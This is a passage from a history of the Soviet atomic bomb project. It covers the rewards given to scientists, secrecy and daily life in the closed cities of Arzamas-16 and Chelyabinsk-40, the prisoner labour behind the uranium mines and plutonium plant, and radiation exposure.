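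In 1953 the two largest prizes went to Andrei Sakharov, who devised the layered design of the first hydrogen bomb, and Igor Tamm, who led Sakharov's group of theorists. Each received 500,000 roubles, a car, a furnished dacha and double pay for as long as he worked on the government's special assignments. The government set aside a further 10 million roubles for others who had worked on the bomb. Stalin and Beria were dead by then, but their successors kept the system of rewards.

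### Did Beria rank the honours by punishment?

According to a well-known story, Beria based the 1949 awards on what he would have done to each man if the bomb had failed. In the version told by PBS's *Russian Politicians, Officials and Administrators*, those he would have shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour, and those who would have received the longest prison terms got the Order of Lenin. PBS introduces the story with "is said to have" and cites no document. According to Weapons and Warfare, the historian David Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the story might be apocryphal but accurately reflected how the scientists felt.

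Similar stories circulate as jokes. *Surely You're Joking, Comrade Beria!* (Wellerstein, 2021) translates several from a collection of "Atomic Fun" on the website of Rosatom, the Russian nuclear agency. In one, Beria visits a muddy building site, where his bed collapses and a prisoner steals his leather coat. The engineers expect him to shoot them, but he returns to Moscow and sends them better food and new furniture. The honours story also replaces an expected execution with a gift, and it too may have started as a joke.

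The decrees suggest a more ordinary explanation, that the government rewarded people for results it had specified in advance. In March 1946 it listed the main rewards and the result required for each, and several of the largest awards of 1949 match that list. Khariton received the million roubles promised for a tested bomb. Riehl received the 700,000 promised for making pure uranium metal on an industrial scale, and Dollezhal received the same sum, which was promised for designing a plutonium plant.

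The list of winners alone cannot show whether the story is true, because a ranking by responsibility would look much like a ranking by punishment. The man in charge of a task would get the largest prize if it succeeded and most of the blame if it failed. But the published terms of the awards can be explained without Beria having drawn up a list of executions, and the people who tell the story cite no document showing that he did.

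### Honours nobody could mention

The atomic awards were secret, although Stalin Prizes were normally announced publicly. On 5 March 1950, *Pravda* printed the public prizes for 1949, and the Tomsk newspaper *Krasnoe Znamya* (1950) celebrated them as a sign that Soviet science was flourishing. *Stalin Prize Laureates for 1949* (1950), a physics journal's account, begins with two astronomers at an Armenian observatory who had discovered a new type of star system. The published lists did not mention that the state had just given two physicists a million roubles each.

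An atomic laureate held the same title as the astronomers but could not explain how he had won it, so he could gain respect mostly from those who already knew about the work, such as his colleagues, his director and the Special Committee. Their opinion had practical consequences. Artemov writes that successful managers and teams rose in status and could expect further privileges, while unsuccessful lines of work lost funding and sometimes closed. Recognition could also come quickly. Avrorin, the graduate the personnel office had sent to Sarov without asking him, received a state order and a promotion within a year.

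Some of the satisfaction did not depend on public recognition. Sakharov said in one of his last interviews that he had been attracted by the scale of the problems and the chance to show what he could do, above all to himself. For a few people, a reputation made in secret eventually led to a prominent public position. The last three presidents of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Mstislav Keldysh, Anatoly Aleksandrov and Gury Marchuk, had all made their names as organisers of research in the atomic project.

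## Arzamas-16, the weapon designers' closed city

Khariton, Sakharov and Tamm were working at Arzamas-16 when they won their prizes. Scientists in this closed city had better food and equipment than most of their colleagues elsewhere, but they needed permission to leave, and security officers read their letters. Scientists the project badly needed could disagree with officials more openly than most Soviet citizens dared to.

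### The monastery at Sarov

KB-11, the bureau the city grew around, began as a section of Kurchatov's Laboratory No. 2. *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, Establishing Design Bureau No. 11* (1946), dated 9 April, turned the section into a design bureau and appointed Pavel Zernov, a deputy minister of transport machine building, to run it.

Zernov, Khariton and Kurchatov chose Sarov as the site, a settlement that had grown up around a famous Orthodox monastery in the forest about 400 kilometres from Moscow. According to *The politics of nuclear cultural heritage in a closed city* (Rindzevičiūtė, 2025), the Soviet authorities dispersed the monks in 1927 and used the buildings for refugees, then for an NKVD colony for young offenders, and during the war for a factory. The designers therefore got a remote place that already had workshops and woods where they could set off explosives.

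The government planned the site in the same resolution that set the deadline for the bomb, *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946). The resolution let the Ministry of Internal Affairs take up to 100 square kilometres of a nature reserve in Mordovia, which included Sarov, and start building without an approved design or cost estimate. The ministry had just over three months to finish the first stage and brought in about 10,000 prisoners to do the work.

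### The rules and when they began

The resolution also gave Zernov, Vannikov and the ministers of state security and internal affairs two weeks to design a security system for the site. The main restrictions followed over the next two years.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1946 | Pavel Meshik, the general who oversaw secrecy at the First Chief Directorate, writes to Zernov about limiting business and private trips out of the site |
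| 27 December 1946 | An internal order tightens security at the site |
| 1947 | The government takes Sarov out of Mordovia's administration and out of official records |
| 9 June 1947 | A decree makes it a crime to disclose any information about atomic work |
| July 1947 | The Special Committee orders the isolation of the atomic sites and the land for their future towns |
| 25 September 1948 | The government extends the use of code words across the atomic industry |

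The two measures of 1946 appear among the declassified KB-11 papers in *Lev Altshuler's Extreme States* (2011), a book about one of the bureau's leading experimental physicists. The papers also include a September 1948 report that P. A. Lyubchenko, the head of the site's construction department, had been arrested for disclosing a state secret.

By 1948 the town was completely cut off, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017). Its first cover name was Arzamas-60, but officials worried that the number would reveal the town's distance in kilometres from the real Arzamas, so they changed it to Arzamas-16. Officials also did not trust typists, so scientists wrote their reports by hand and replaced sensitive terms with code words, such as "zero point" for a neutron. In its own resolution of June 1946, the government called the bomb a "jet engine"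 and plutonium "heavy fuel".

Residents had a numbered postal address under another town's name. In the atomic towns, security officers opened private letters, tapped telephones and used informers to find out what people said at home. On Beria's orders, they watched even Kurchatov. Khariton and other leading scientists had round-the-clock bodyguards who protected them but also made private meetings difficult.

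Until the mid-1950s, people in the atomic towns had almost no contact with close relatives outside. Those limits then eased, but Sarov stayed off public maps until 1990 and is still a closed city.

### Who knew what

Secrecy also applied among the scientists. In *Soviet Atomic Project and FIAN* (2022), Boris Altshuler, Lev Altshuler's son, writes that only Khariton, the theorist Yakov Zeldovich and probably Khariton's deputy Kirill Shchelkin knew of the spies' data on the American bomb that the scientists at Sarov were copying. Lev Altshuler used to ask Khariton why they were building an inferior design and never got a clear answer.

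Altshuler had good reason to ask, because he, Zeldovich and two colleagues had proposed a better bomb in a paper known as the "Report of Four". The designers tested a bomb of this kind in 1951. It was smaller than the first one and about twice as powerful, yielding 40 kilotons against 22. Beria had insisted on copying the American design because he knew what Stalin might do to him if the first test failed. His choice also made technical sense, since the Americans had already shown that their design worked. But most of the people who had to carry it out could not be told the reason for it.

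Istvan Hargittai, a chemist who has written about the lives of Soviet scientists, says the designers found it frustrating to work on solutions supplied by spies without bringing in their own ideas. They had more freedom with the hydrogen bomb, because the spies had supplied less. When Sakharov visited in 1949, Zeldovich advised him to know as little as possible about things that did not concern him, since Khariton had "taken on the burden of knowing it all".

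### Food, housing and scientific work

The government spent freely on the bureau from the beginning. Under the resolution of June 1946, staff sent to the site received 75 to 100 per cent on top of their salaries, which explains the supplement the student Litvinov earned. They also got three meals a day at work and a special ration, in a year when drought caused famine in parts of the country. Leading staff and scientists received a larger ration ("letter A") than everyone else ("letter B").

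The resolution ordered a kilometre of silk cloth, 1,200 metres of carpet and 800,000 roubles' worth of furniture. The bureau received up to 5,000 technical books, and copies of new Soviet publications in physics, chemistry, mathematics and fiction. It also had 5,000 dollars for books and journals, presumably foreign ones, which few Soviet scientists could then have bought themselves. Zernov had the use of three aircraft.

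Lev Altshuler said that the designers "lived very well" and that their families lacked nothing. He was speaking mainly of leading researchers, who had large villas, usually shared by two families. Junior staff lived in hostels. M. I. Feodoritova, a mathematician who arrived in 1953, got on so badly with her roommates that she and a friend would come home to find their belongings in the corridor. Vlasova (2000) writes in *Academician at the Installation* that Mikhail Lavrentiev, a senior mathematician at the bureau, solved the problem by persuading the director to let several young scientists live in a two-storey cottage that was standing empty for a party secretary who had not yet arrived. They stayed for some months.

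Lavrentiev had come because KB-11's leaders asked for him by name. In early 1953 they wrote to Pavlov at the First Chief Directorate that a planned atomic artillery shell needed a first-rate specialist in fluid mechanics. The request was typical of Khariton, who held that the bureau should know five or ten times more than its immediate task required. Young researchers worked on important problems beside some of the country's best physicists and mathematicians, and visited Lavrentiev in the evening for tea and argument. Moscow had such scientists too, but perhaps not as many with so much time for junior colleagues.

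The leading designers could also get decisions quickly. Kurchatov, Khariton and Zernov reported to the Special Committee every month, and the site had a secure government telephone line. Even before he moved to Sarov, Sakharov often attended meetings in the Kremlin that ended at four in the morning. The other participants went home by car, but Sakharov had no car and told nobody, so if he could not find a taxi he walked the 12 to 15 kilometres home.

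Sarov's comforts did not make people want to stay for good, and Moscow remained a valuable alternative. Rindzevičiūtė reports that some of the first scientists had expected to do their job and "leave peacefully" after the first bomb. The government had encouraged this hope by reserving the homes they left behind. Leading scientists later received Moscow flats and could visit them, while ordinary staff could not. Recruiters went on to attract young scientists by promising them a flat and a residence permit in Moscow, and some prominent people left Sarov to keep their Moscow permits.

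### Was the closed city modelled on the camps?

Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that the closed cities "echoed and appropriated" the Gulag's physical isolation and its "language of obfuscation". The isolation came from fences, guards and passes. For the language, officials used numbers, box addresses and invented names so that nobody could tell from a document where a place was or what happened there.

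The camps used such practices first. Siddiqi cites a 1939 order on controlling prisoners' letters and a 1943 instruction on passes in NKVD camps. The methods could easily have spread, because the ministry that ran the camps also built the atomic sites, and its minister helped design the security system at Sarov.

In memoirs quoted by sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb*, Sakharov similarly described Arzamas-16 as a symbiosis of an ultra-modern research institute and "a large camp". Between 1950 and 1953, he saw prisoners walk past his curtained windows every morning in long grey lines, followed by guard dogs.

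These similarities do not show that the camps were the main model. The Soviet arms industry had used numbered factories since the 1920s, and Vannikov had spent his career in it. Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, also had a fence, passes, censored mail and a box-number address, though the United States had no Gulag to copy. Any state that wanted to hide a weapons laboratory might have adopted similar rules.

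The comparison with the camps also leaves out the food, pay and scientific work, and the influence that leading scientists had over their managers. Khariton could not replace a physicist who knew how metals behave under an explosion as easily as a camp commander could replace a man who dug foundations, and both he and the physicist knew it. The Gulag therefore helps explain how the state kept people inside the fence, but it explains little about why they worked hard there.

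### How Sakharov and Tamm came to Sarov

Recruiters first approached Sakharov in 1946, when he was a graduate student at FIAN, the physics institute of the Academy of Sciences in Moscow. He declined then and again in 1947. According to *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he did not want to give up fundamental physics or leave Igor Tamm, his teacher and the head of FIAN's theoretical department. He suffered no apparent punishment and received his doctorate in 1947.

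The government then recruited Tamm. Zeldovich's team was struggling with the "pipe", a hydrogen bomb design based on intelligence from the United States. On 10 June 1948 the Council of Ministers ordered several institutes to set up groups to help. Tamm headed the group at FIAN, which included Sakharov, Vitaly Ginzburg, Yuri Romanov, Efim Fradkin and Semyon Belenky, Tamm's deputy. This time, Sakharov wrote, "nobody bothered to ask my consent". The order also removed one of his reasons for refusing, because he could now stay with Tamm only by working on the bomb.

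Belenky expected the group to spend its time flattering Zeldovich, but after two months Sakharov proposed a bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium, the *sloika* (layer cake). Ginzburg then suggested using lithium-6 deuteride as the fuel. That autumn the state gave Sakharov a flat in place of his 14-square-metre room, and Zeldovich joked that this was the first peaceful use of fusion energy.

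Sakharov's success made him harder to punish and to release. In the autumn of 1948, a general from the security services invited him to join the Communist Party. Sakharov refused and was not punished, even though he told the general that he condemned the mass arrests of innocent people and the violence against the peasants.

A few months later Sakharov learned that he would have to move. In his memoirs, he describes a meeting at which Vannikov told him and Tamm that Sakharov must work permanently with Khariton. Tamm objected that applied work would waste a gifted theorist. Vannikov then took a telephone call and told them that Beria strongly requested their agreement. According to sakharov.space, an offer from Beria was impossible to refuse.

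Sakharov moved to Sarov in March 1950, and the government sent Tamm there in early April. Romanov also moved there. Tamm returned to Moscow in 1954, the year after the hydrogen bomb test, but Sakharov stayed until the authorities removed him from secret work in 1968.

Other members of the group escaped the transfer. Belenky was too ill, and the authorities considered Ginzburg politically unreliable. Ginzburg writes in *Bygone days*, a chapter of his memoirs, that he was "only too glad" to stay behind, since he had little classified work once the others had left and could do physics he enjoyed. Around the end of 1951, the secrecy office at his institute stopped him reading his own classified papers. He had supplied one of the two main ideas for the bomb, but he visited Sarov only once, in 1955.

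### The reasons the designers gave

Sakharov's explanation for working on weapons changed over time. He wrote that he could not help seeing how terrible and inhuman the work was, but the war that had just ended was inhuman too. He had not fought in that war and felt like a soldier in this new, scientific one. Kurchatov also used to call the scientists soldiers. By Sakharov's account, he and his colleagues adopted ideas such as strategic balance and mutual deterrence only gradually, so these cannot have been his full reason for starting.

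Stalin's death in March 1953 affected Sakharov strongly, and he wrote to his wife about Stalin's humanity. He was soon ashamed of the letter. Looking back, he thought he had been committed to a goal he believed Stalin shared, which was to make the country strong enough to prevent another war. But he also thought he had needed an "illusory world" to justify himself because he had put so much of himself into the work. If he was right, some of his belief in the project came from working on it.

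L. V. Pariyskaya, who did calculations for Sakharov at FIAN, remembered him as less confident. One day he came in late and exhausted, clutched his head, whispered that it was horror and asked what he was doing. She sent him home. He came back the next day and said he had slept for 13 hours. Her account appeared more than fifty years later, and it is unclear from it whether his conscience or lack of sleep was troubling him.

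Lev Altshuler joined in 1946, when Khariton invited him and his friend Veniamin Tsukerman, a specialist in filming explosions with X-rays. Altshuler recalled walking through Moscow that summer with a former artillery commander, who looked at the people out strolling and said he saw them turn into shadows, evaporated by an atomic explosion. Altshuler said that for anyone who understood what was coming, building Soviet atomic weapons quickly had become a "categorical imperative", a duty that held regardless of one's other wishes.

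Khariton also looked back with pride, in the 1990s, on how a country ruined by war had ended the American nuclear monopoly in four years. He probably had few illusions about the government he served. The authorities had arrested his father in 1940 and sent him to the Gulag, and Khariton told his grandson that Beria was the most terrible person he had ever met. Tsukerman, who was losing his sight, wrote more about the work itself. In the memoirs he published with his wife, Zinaida Azarkh, he described senior researchers who devoted themselves fully to the job, working 12 to 14 hours a day with hardly any days off.

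Sakharov, Altshuler and Khariton all gave the American bomb as a reason, and none of the four put money or fear first. Most of their accounts date from decades later, when the project had succeeded and patriotism was a more attractive motive to remember than fear. But Sakharov and Altshuler openly criticized the Soviet state and had little reason to flatter it. All four were leading scientists, so the rank and file may have had different reasons.

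The project also offered some of them safety. Hargittai points out that several of the most prominent physicists at Sarov were Jewish, and that their weapons work protected them between 1948 and 1953, when Stalin campaigned against Jews and parts of science. Zeldovich took refuge at Sarov when he got into trouble in Moscow. For people in his position, leaving the project could have been more dangerous than staying.

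### How freely they could speak

The leading scientists spoke surprisingly openly with one another. Tamm regularly listened to the BBC in English and Russian, which was very unusual at the time, and told Sakharov and Romanov the news over breakfast and lunch.

Lev Altshuler went further and contradicted the party in front of its officials. In August 1948 the party had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and many geneticists had lost their posts. Two years later a commission came to Sarov to check the political views of senior staff. Sakharov recalled that when its members asked him about the chromosome theory of heredity, he said he thought it was correct, and they exchanged glances but did nothing. Altshuler gave the same answer more bluntly, and the commission wanted him dismissed.

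Altshuler's colleagues went to Zavenyagin, who was visiting the site. As Sakharov remembered it, Zavenyagin called Altshuler's behaviour hooliganism but agreed to take no action for the time being and see how he behaved. On 24 January 1952, in response to a proposal to remove Altshuler from KB-11, Khariton sent Beria an assessment of Altshuler's work, which is among the declassified papers in *Lev Altshuler's Extreme States*. Altshuler himself said that Khariton telephoned Beria, who asked only whether he needed the man very much and let the matter drop when Khariton said yes. The account of the call comes from memory, but the assessment shows that the threat was real and that Khariton responded by vouching for Altshuler's usefulness.

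Altshuler stayed at Sarov until 1969. His defence of genetics did not help the geneticists, and he could speak safely only as long as Khariton and Zavenyagin were willing to protect him.

### The conference that did not take place

For years, party philosophers had attacked relativity and quantum mechanics, much as Lysenko attacked genetics. They called the theories "idealist" because they supposedly treated the world as a product of the mind. *The nuclear shield in the ’thirty-year war’ of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) connects physicists' long resistance to these attacks with the history of the Soviet bomb.

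In 1949 officials prepared a national conference of physicists. Boris Altshuler writes that the critics meant to use it to condemn both theories and destroy FIAN as a "den of idealism". The authorities cancelled it at short notice without giving a reason. Altshuler dates the cancellation to early May, a few days before the planned opening on May 10, while Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* dates it to March.

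There are several stories about why the meeting was cancelled. In one, security officers woke the theorist Vladimir Fock at night in Leningrad and flew him to Moscow, where he had to explain at a Kremlin blackboard why the bomb needed quantum mechanics and relativity. In another, Beria asked Kurchatov whether the theories were really idealist, and Kurchatov replied that without them there would be no bomb. Boris Altshuler reasons that only Stalin could have cancelled the meeting, because such campaigns were his initiative. That is likely, but it is an inference from how the system worked.

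The physicists certainly used this argument later. After a naval newspaper attacked "reactionary Einsteinism" in June 1952, eleven of them wrote to Beria that December. They called the article ignorant and told him that relativity and quantum theory were the basis of atomic technology. The signatories included Tamm, Landau, Alikhanov, Kikoin, Flerov and Sakharov, who was the most junior. Kurchatov supported them. sakharov.space credits the letter with preventing a purge of physics. It may have helped, but Stalin died three months later, and much of the ideological pressure then eased.

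The best-known line about the cancelled conference is Stalin's supposed instruction to leave the physicists in peace, since "we can always shoot them later". No known document records Stalin saying it. Holloway gives it as something Beria said he had heard from Stalin, and other people then repeated Beria's words. Beria also had good reason to want the physicists frightened and grateful. Kurchatov's notes from January 1946, in which Stalin promises scientists cars and dachas, are much better evidence of how Stalin talked about them.

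## Chelyabinsk-40 and the prisoners who built the atomic sites

The designers at Arzamas-16 worked in a laboratory, but their bomb needed plutonium, and a plutonium plant is a vast factory employing thousands, as the historian Kate Brown points out in *The Forsaken* (2010). Chelyabinsk-40 used two labour systems at once. Selected operators ran the plant and lived in a comfortable town that they could not freely leave. Prisoners, conscript soldiers and former prisoners built the plant and the town, and lived in barracks. The project had begun to use forced labour even earlier, in the uranium mines.

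### The uranium mines

The Soviet Union mined no uranium until the war. In November 1942 the State Defense Committee ordered a mine at Taboshar in Tajikistan and assigned it to the civilian commissariat for non-ferrous metals. Zhores Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, explains why the commissariat achieved so little. Some of the deposits were up to 450 kilometres from the processing plant, along mountain paths. A donkey could carry 75 to 100 kilograms, and a tonne of uranium concentrate required about 2,000 tonnes of ore. In July 1943 the committee ordered 450 students to work there during their holidays, but this was hopeless because the mines had not yet been dug. There was no housing and nobody volunteered. At the end of 1944 the entire Soviet uranium industry employed 500 people.

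On 8 December 1944 Stalin transferred the mines to the NKVD. Kuznetsov's *History of the Atomic Project in the Urals* (2009) mentions a decree of the same date that gave 2,000 workers searching for uranium a second course at dinner and 200 grams of bread without ration coupons. The extra food was valuable because the country was hungry, but the NKVD did not rely on it. In February 1945 it decided to send Crimean Tatars, whom the state had already deported from their homeland, and prisoners from other camps who had experience of mining, chemistry or machinery. By August 2,295 prisoners were working at Combine No. 6, the new organisation for all the Central Asian mines.

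The combine produced seven tonnes of concentrate in 1945 and 66 tonnes in 1947. Medvedev attributes the increase to the change of management and the new workers. By then the combine had also acquired 18 mines and seven processing plants, so labour alone cannot explain the increase, although building them took labour too.

By 1950 the combine had 18,000 people, of whom 7,210 were prisoners. Several thousand of the others were deportees, including Moldavians who had been entitled to go home since 1948. The combine kept them illegally because they might talk about the uranium. In 1950, as a compromise, the officials responsible began moving them away from digging at the mine face and other life-threatening jobs, but still did not let them leave.

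### Building the plutonium city

In November 1945, the Special Committee chose a site for the plutonium plant on the southern shore of Lake Kyzyl-Tash, 16 kilometres from the Urals town of Kyshtym. Kuznetsov found that Kurchatov had argued for this area partly because its many similarly shaped lakes might confuse enemy reconnaissance aircraft. According to the Nuclear Museum, prisoners first had to build a construction base, then a road and then living quarters.

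The nearest large supply of prisoners was in the industrial camps around Chelyabinsk. On Beria's orders, the security services moved the first 10,000 of them to Kyshtym in July 1946. By the end of 1947 the camp there held 20,376 prisoners. In 1948 the ministry added more people to speed up the work, and the total number of builders, including soldiers, reached about 45,000.

Many of the soldiers were also there because the state distrusted them. Medvedev had letters that several former builders wrote to a newspaper after it published an article on the bomb in 1989. Anatoly Vyshimirsky served in a battalion made up mostly of men who had lived under German occupation, whom he called "people of the second class". When they reached Kyshtym, they found other battalions of former prisoners of war whom the army had not allowed to go home. Another soldier, Anatoly Osipov, recalled that men who had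 never been under occupation were considered "clean", while officers sorted former captives by who had freed them. Men freed by the Americans got the worst barracks, food and clothing. Conditions were better for those freed by the British and better still for those freed by Soviet troops.

Medvedev concludes that there was no real difference between the soldiers and the prisoners. His letters support him on living conditions, but the soldiers had somewhat more freedom, since one of them married a woman who worked at the site and had a child with her. He also says both groups consisted of former prisoners of war and repatriated workers, but one of his own witnesses, I. P. Samokhvalov, was a schoolboy from Chelyabinsk whom the police had arrested for "anti-Sovietism" before he was 16.

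Prisoners seem to have done the most dangerous building work. Osipov wrote that only men with sentences of 10 to 15 years worked on the plant's 151-metre chimney, and that some fell to their deaths every day. His claim of daily deaths is a memory from forty years later, and no record confirms it.

### Why there were two zones

Brown attributes the division of Chelyabinsk-40 to a conflict between security and the shortage of labour. The generals in charge of construction had spent the later part of the war deporting ethnic minorities and removing suspected enemies from territory retaken from the Germans. Those deportations had filled the camps with foreigners and minorities, and in 1946 the generals discovered that large numbers of them were building the country's most secret factory. Beria ordered the managers to get rid of the foreign enemies, but the managers were racing to meet their deadlines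 and could not spare any healthy workers.

They solved the problem by dividing the territory. The plutonium workers, almost all of them Russians, lived well in the inner zone. Prisoners, soldiers, former convicts and local farmers, many of them not Russian, stayed in the zones around it. The managers could then keep workers they did not trust, as long as those workers stayed away from the plutonium.

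This account explains the ethnic difference between the zones better than it explains the fence. Sarov had a double fence too, and the project would surely have closed off a plutonium plant whoever had built it. The zones were also less separate in practice than they were officially. When Simkha Gurevich, a Leningrad physicist whose memoirs were published with D'yakov's study, arrived in 1949, he saw prisoners putting up a building near the central laboratory, under a banner with the slogan that hot work would melt their sentences. Four years later, residents could still wait five minutes or more for a column of prisoners to pass. Residents and prisoners saw each other often but had very different food, housing and prospects.

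### How graduates arrived, and whether they could leave

In *100 Months in Chelyabinsk-40*, G. V. Valsky (2005) describes how he got into the inner zone as a young specialist. He graduated in physics from Leningrad University in January 1953 and went to Moscow with his classmates to learn where they would work. Some had already informally agreed on jobs with institutes in Leningrad or Moscow, but officials had mostly made their decisions, and apparently only bad health could change them. Doctors made Valsky repeat his blood test several times because his white cell count was too high.

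An official then told him to memorize his destination because it was not in his papers. He was to go to Chelyabinsk, ring the bell at 66 Torgovaya Street and ask for the head of the office. On the train he dreamed that Stalin assigned him and the other graduates to a place near his parents' home. From Kyshtym, a bus with frosted windows circled the narrow streets with the new arrivals before taking them to the checkpoint.

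Valsky could not choose his town, but he had some say over his job. The plant's chief engineer wanted to send him to one of the production sites. Valsky telephoned the head of the central laboratory, whose name was on his papers, and within days he had a post there. The job paid 1,200 roubles a month, about twice an average worker's wage, plus supplements for hazardous work and special conditions, and he felt almost rich. The town had a free bus service timed to the shifts, a beach, a sailing club and boats for hire. In summer, guards in fast launches patrolled the lake to stop anyone who crossed a line of buoys.

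Leaving the town was difficult. In the spring of 1953, Valsky's classmate Zhenya Litvinenko asked to travel to Leningrad to marry his fiancée, as he had promised to do once he had a job. Officials refused for security reasons. They also refused to bring her to the town, because they admitted only people with skills the plant needed, after a long check. They told him that in the meantime he would meet and fall in love with another girl, one they had already vetted. He did, and soon invited Valsky to the wedding. Valsky stayed in the town until June 1961.

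Gurevich had an easier time. In March 1949 the Leningrad party headquarters called him in and sent him to the Urals without his family. He already had a doctorate-level degree, and Kurchatov put him in charge of a new laboratory, whose requests for staff and equipment were quickly met. He left in 1950. According to the foreword to his memoirs, managers tried to keep young scientists with degrees by offering them cottages with land. Perhaps he could leave because he had come on an official business trip, while Valsky had come on a graduate's compulsory assignment. Managers may also have thought that a scientist of Gurevich's standing, unlike a new graduate, was worth persuading.

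### Radiation and who knew about it

Few operators understood the risk that came with their pay and housing. Brown writes in *Empire of Calamity* that security officials made workers memorise complicated plans and procedures but kept them ignorant of the harm the materials could do. Valsky recalled that even the written instructions at the chemical plant called plutonium "copper" and uranium "tin", so new chemists wondered how these metals could behave as described. A chemist who did not know what was in a vessel could hardly judge how dangerous it was. In a 2013 talk at the Wilson Center, Brown asked why Chelyabinsk-40 and its American counterpart at Hanford had produced no significant whistleblowers for decades, although hundreds of thousands of people had worked at them. At Chelyabinsk-40, one reason may be that many operators did not know there was anything to report.

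Scientists knew more about the danger. Gurevich always carried a dosimeter when he visited the reactor, and an alarm sounded when radiation in the hall rose as the crane lifted out fuel. By 1953 even a newcomer like Valsky could tell from the hazard supplement in his pay that the work was unhealthy, though not how unhealthy.

The best figures come from a 1995 Russian history of the first bomb, which Medvedev cites. In 1951 workers at the radiochemical plant, where they dissolved irradiated uranium in acid to extract the plutonium, received an average of 113 rem (a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological harm), about 30 times the annual limit in force when Medvedev wrote. A dose of around 100 rem can cause acute radiation sickness if received all at once, but does its damage more slowly if spread over a year. Doctors diagnosed radiation sickness in 2,089 workers while the plant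 was establishing production.

The true doses were probably higher. The plant had almost no monitoring in its first months. The film badges it introduced later were imprecise and measured only gamma rays from outside the body, so they missed the plutonium dust that people inhaled. Workers did not get proper respirators until 1952.

The shortage of uranium led to the worst episode. The first reactor held about 39,000 uranium blocks in aluminium tubes surrounded by graphite, and water ran through the tubes to cool the blocks. After some months the tubes corroded and water leaked into the graphite, which had to stay dry. The operators shut the reactor down on 20 January 1949. Dropping the blocks into the water basin below, as in a normal unloading, would have damaged many of them, and the country did not have enough fresh uranium to refill the reactor. Beria, Vannikov, Zavenyagin and Kurchatov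 decided to have the blocks pulled up into the reactor hall and sorted by hand, so that the good ones could go back in.

The work took 39 days. Slavsky, then the reactor's chief engineer, recalled that all the men at the plant took part, along with thousands of prisoners. Kurchatov went in first and inspected blocks himself. Slavsky said of the danger, "We simply didn't know anything," but added that Kurchatov did. This was a choice to expose people rather than lose plutonium, and the official history describes it in much the same way.

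Medvedev writes that this operation "undoubtedly" had more victims than the cleanup after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. It may have killed many people, but he also says that the number of victims is unknown, so he cannot know how it compares. The camp lost about 3,000 prisoners during 1949, but he concedes that there were other reasons for this, since most of the construction was finished.

Nobody can settle the question, because prisoners had no dosimeters and the plant kept no statistics on them or on the soldiers. Angelina Guskova, one of the plant's first doctors, described treating 13 prisoners in 1951 who had dug a trench beside the radiochemical plant. The soil was so contaminated that three of them developed acute radiation sickness, and one had received a fatal dose. Their cases are known only from her recollection. Brown argues that such people's exposures often went unrecorded because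 of their low status, so the figure of 2,089 covers the privileged part of the workforce.

Villagers were also outside the system. The plant poured liquid waste into the Techa river, and people downstream kept drinking from it because warning them would have revealed the plant. Later official reports recorded 124,000 people affected and 935 cases of radiation sickness. The authorities did not begin resettling about 8,000 of them until 1955. Brown considers the whole catastrophe worse than an attack like the one on Hiroshima. The recorded illnesses show far less harm than that, but the records omit most of the people she is writing about.

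The plant recruited graduates to get the staff it needed. Valsky thought the 1953 intake was especially large, and it included 15 chemists from Leningrad University alone, 14 of them women. Some of the newcomers may have replaced people who were too ill to continue, but the plant was also expanding, and Valsky does not say which posts they filled. The repeated blood tests in Moscow suggest that the plant at least wanted them to be healthy when they started.

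### Prisoners who knew too much

Sakharov heard that about 50 prisoners at Sarov, all former soldiers, had once broken out, and that interior ministry troops surrounded and killed them. He put the force at three divisions, which seems high. Afterwards, he wrote, the authorities replaced prisoners serving long sentences, who had nothing to lose, with people on shorter ones. They were less likely to revolt, but they would soon be free, which became a problem because they knew where the site was. Brown also found that camp labour was less docile than historians had assumed. In *Kate Brown: Plutopia*, an interview with the history blog Process, she says that prisoners made plutonium production unruly and dangerous.

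Sarov's camp opened in May 1946 with prisoners from nearby Mordovia. In May 1948 the government amnestied prisoners with short sentences, and by 30 August the camp had freed 2,292 of them. Their managers wanted most of them to stay as hired workers, and the ministry would not let them out of the zone. They had no proper clothes and worked badly. Many said openly that they had served their time and did not want to be in prison again.

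On 7 December 1948 the Ministry of Internal Affairs ordered that "all prisoners (2,000) freed from work" at Sarov should go to special camp No. 5, a camp for "especially dangerous" political prisoners in the Magadan region, in the far north-east. Medvedev believes that these were the people freed in August, which is plausible because the numbers are close and some of the 2,292 could have stayed on. But the wording could equally mean prisoners whom the construction site no longer needed and who were still serving their sentences. He also says that the two zeros at the start of the order's number show that Stalin gave the instruction himself, but two zeros normally just marked an order as top secret, and the ministry used them for routine reorganisations.

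The evidence for 1949 is much better. Samokhvalov, the schoolboy prisoner, had finished his term at Chelyabinsk-40. That September, guards loaded him and other freed people into cattle wagons. They crossed the Sea of Okhotsk on the steamer *Soviet Latvia*, and he ended up at a mine called "Longed-for One". Tamara L. had set out in August with the soldier she had married and their three-month-old baby. They sailed on the *Nogin* and ended up at the same mine, where families lived in mud huts. In Magadan, officials made the soldiers sign three-year contracts.

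Sergei Melnikov, a local researcher, later found records of both ships in the archives of the Magadan police. They carried 2,370 and 2,285 people, whom officials called the "special contingent". By the end of the 1949 shipping season 5,665 had arrived, and by January 1952 there were 10,348, working under guard at mines up to 1,175 kilometres from Magadan. Officials tried to keep people from different atomic sites apart so that nobody could learn about a second site. Kuznetsov confirms that the policy was general. When construction ended, the ministry was to move all the builders, including soldiers and hired workers, to its other sites. Many of them ended up in the same region, though they had done nothing wrong.

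Secrecy seems to have been the reason, since at Obninsk, a less secret nuclear research town, the authorities did not exile prisoners when they finished building, and staff could resign. The state began to release the special contingent in 1954 and 1955, but barred its members from the border regions and made them promise never to talk about their work.

The exile also undercut the camps' main incentive. According to the banner Gurevich saw, prisoners could shorten their sentences by working hard, but for many of them earlier release meant being sent to Magadan sooner. Most probably did not know this in 1948, but guards and managers could hardly have kept it secret for long once the trains started leaving.

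### Did millions of prisoners build the bomb?

Medvedev wrote in an earlier article for The Moscow Times, *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, that the project had used millions of prisoners. He thought most of them were skilled people whom the Germans had taken for forced labour and Stalin had sent to camps when they came home. The figures in his later article are much smaller.

| Site | Date | Prisoners |
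|---|---|---|
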